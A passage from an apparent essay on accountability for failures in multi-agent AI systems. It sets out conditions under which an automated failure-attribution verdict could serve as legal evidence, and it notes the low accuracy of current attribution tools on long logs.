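Assigning duties without the means to perform them could create new crumple zones, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over. The operators at Three Mile Island were responsible for a reactor whose condition they could not properly see. A reviewer should have the order on the screen, enough time to read it and the authority to stop the payment. If the company provides none of these, the duty to prevent the loss belongs to whoever designed the reviewer's job.

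### When an automated verdict could be evidence

The builders of *DCFA* say that its output is not a mechanism for judging accountability, but a company, an insurer or a court may still want to use such a verdict. Fair use as evidence would require at least these conditions:

- The log is complete for the period in question, and the agents could not have altered it. Investigators have checked it against records kept elsewhere.
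- The tool states its selection rule, since the earliest decisive error and the last missed chance can point to different parties.
- The tool can return several causes, or answer that the log does not settle the matter.
- Researchers have measured its error rate on similar systems and logs of similar length, including which agents or people it tends to blame wrongly.
- Someone has corrected the named step and rerun the same version of the system many times, alongside unedited runs.
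- Whoever stands to lose from the verdict can inspect the log, the tool and its instructions, and can commission another analysis.
- Investigators have also examined relevant decisions outside the log, such as staffing, permissions and changes to approval rules.
- A person or body with no stake in the result decides whether anyone breached a duty.

American federal courts already consider whether an expert's method has been tested and what its error rate is. Current attribution tools would do poorly on error rate. The method with the best *Who&When* result covered earlier found the labelled step in just over half of the runs, and it did far worse on long logs. Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and the method's verdicts on long logs would fall far short of that standard.

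More accurate tools would help establish the facts. In the refund case, a verdict that met these conditions could be good evidence that asking for the currency at step 1 would have prevented the loss. It would not establish that the planning agent, its developer or the engineer who wrote its instructions was at fault. A company that relied on the verdict should also have to produce records showing who dropped the approval rule, what that person knew, and who had agreed to the change.
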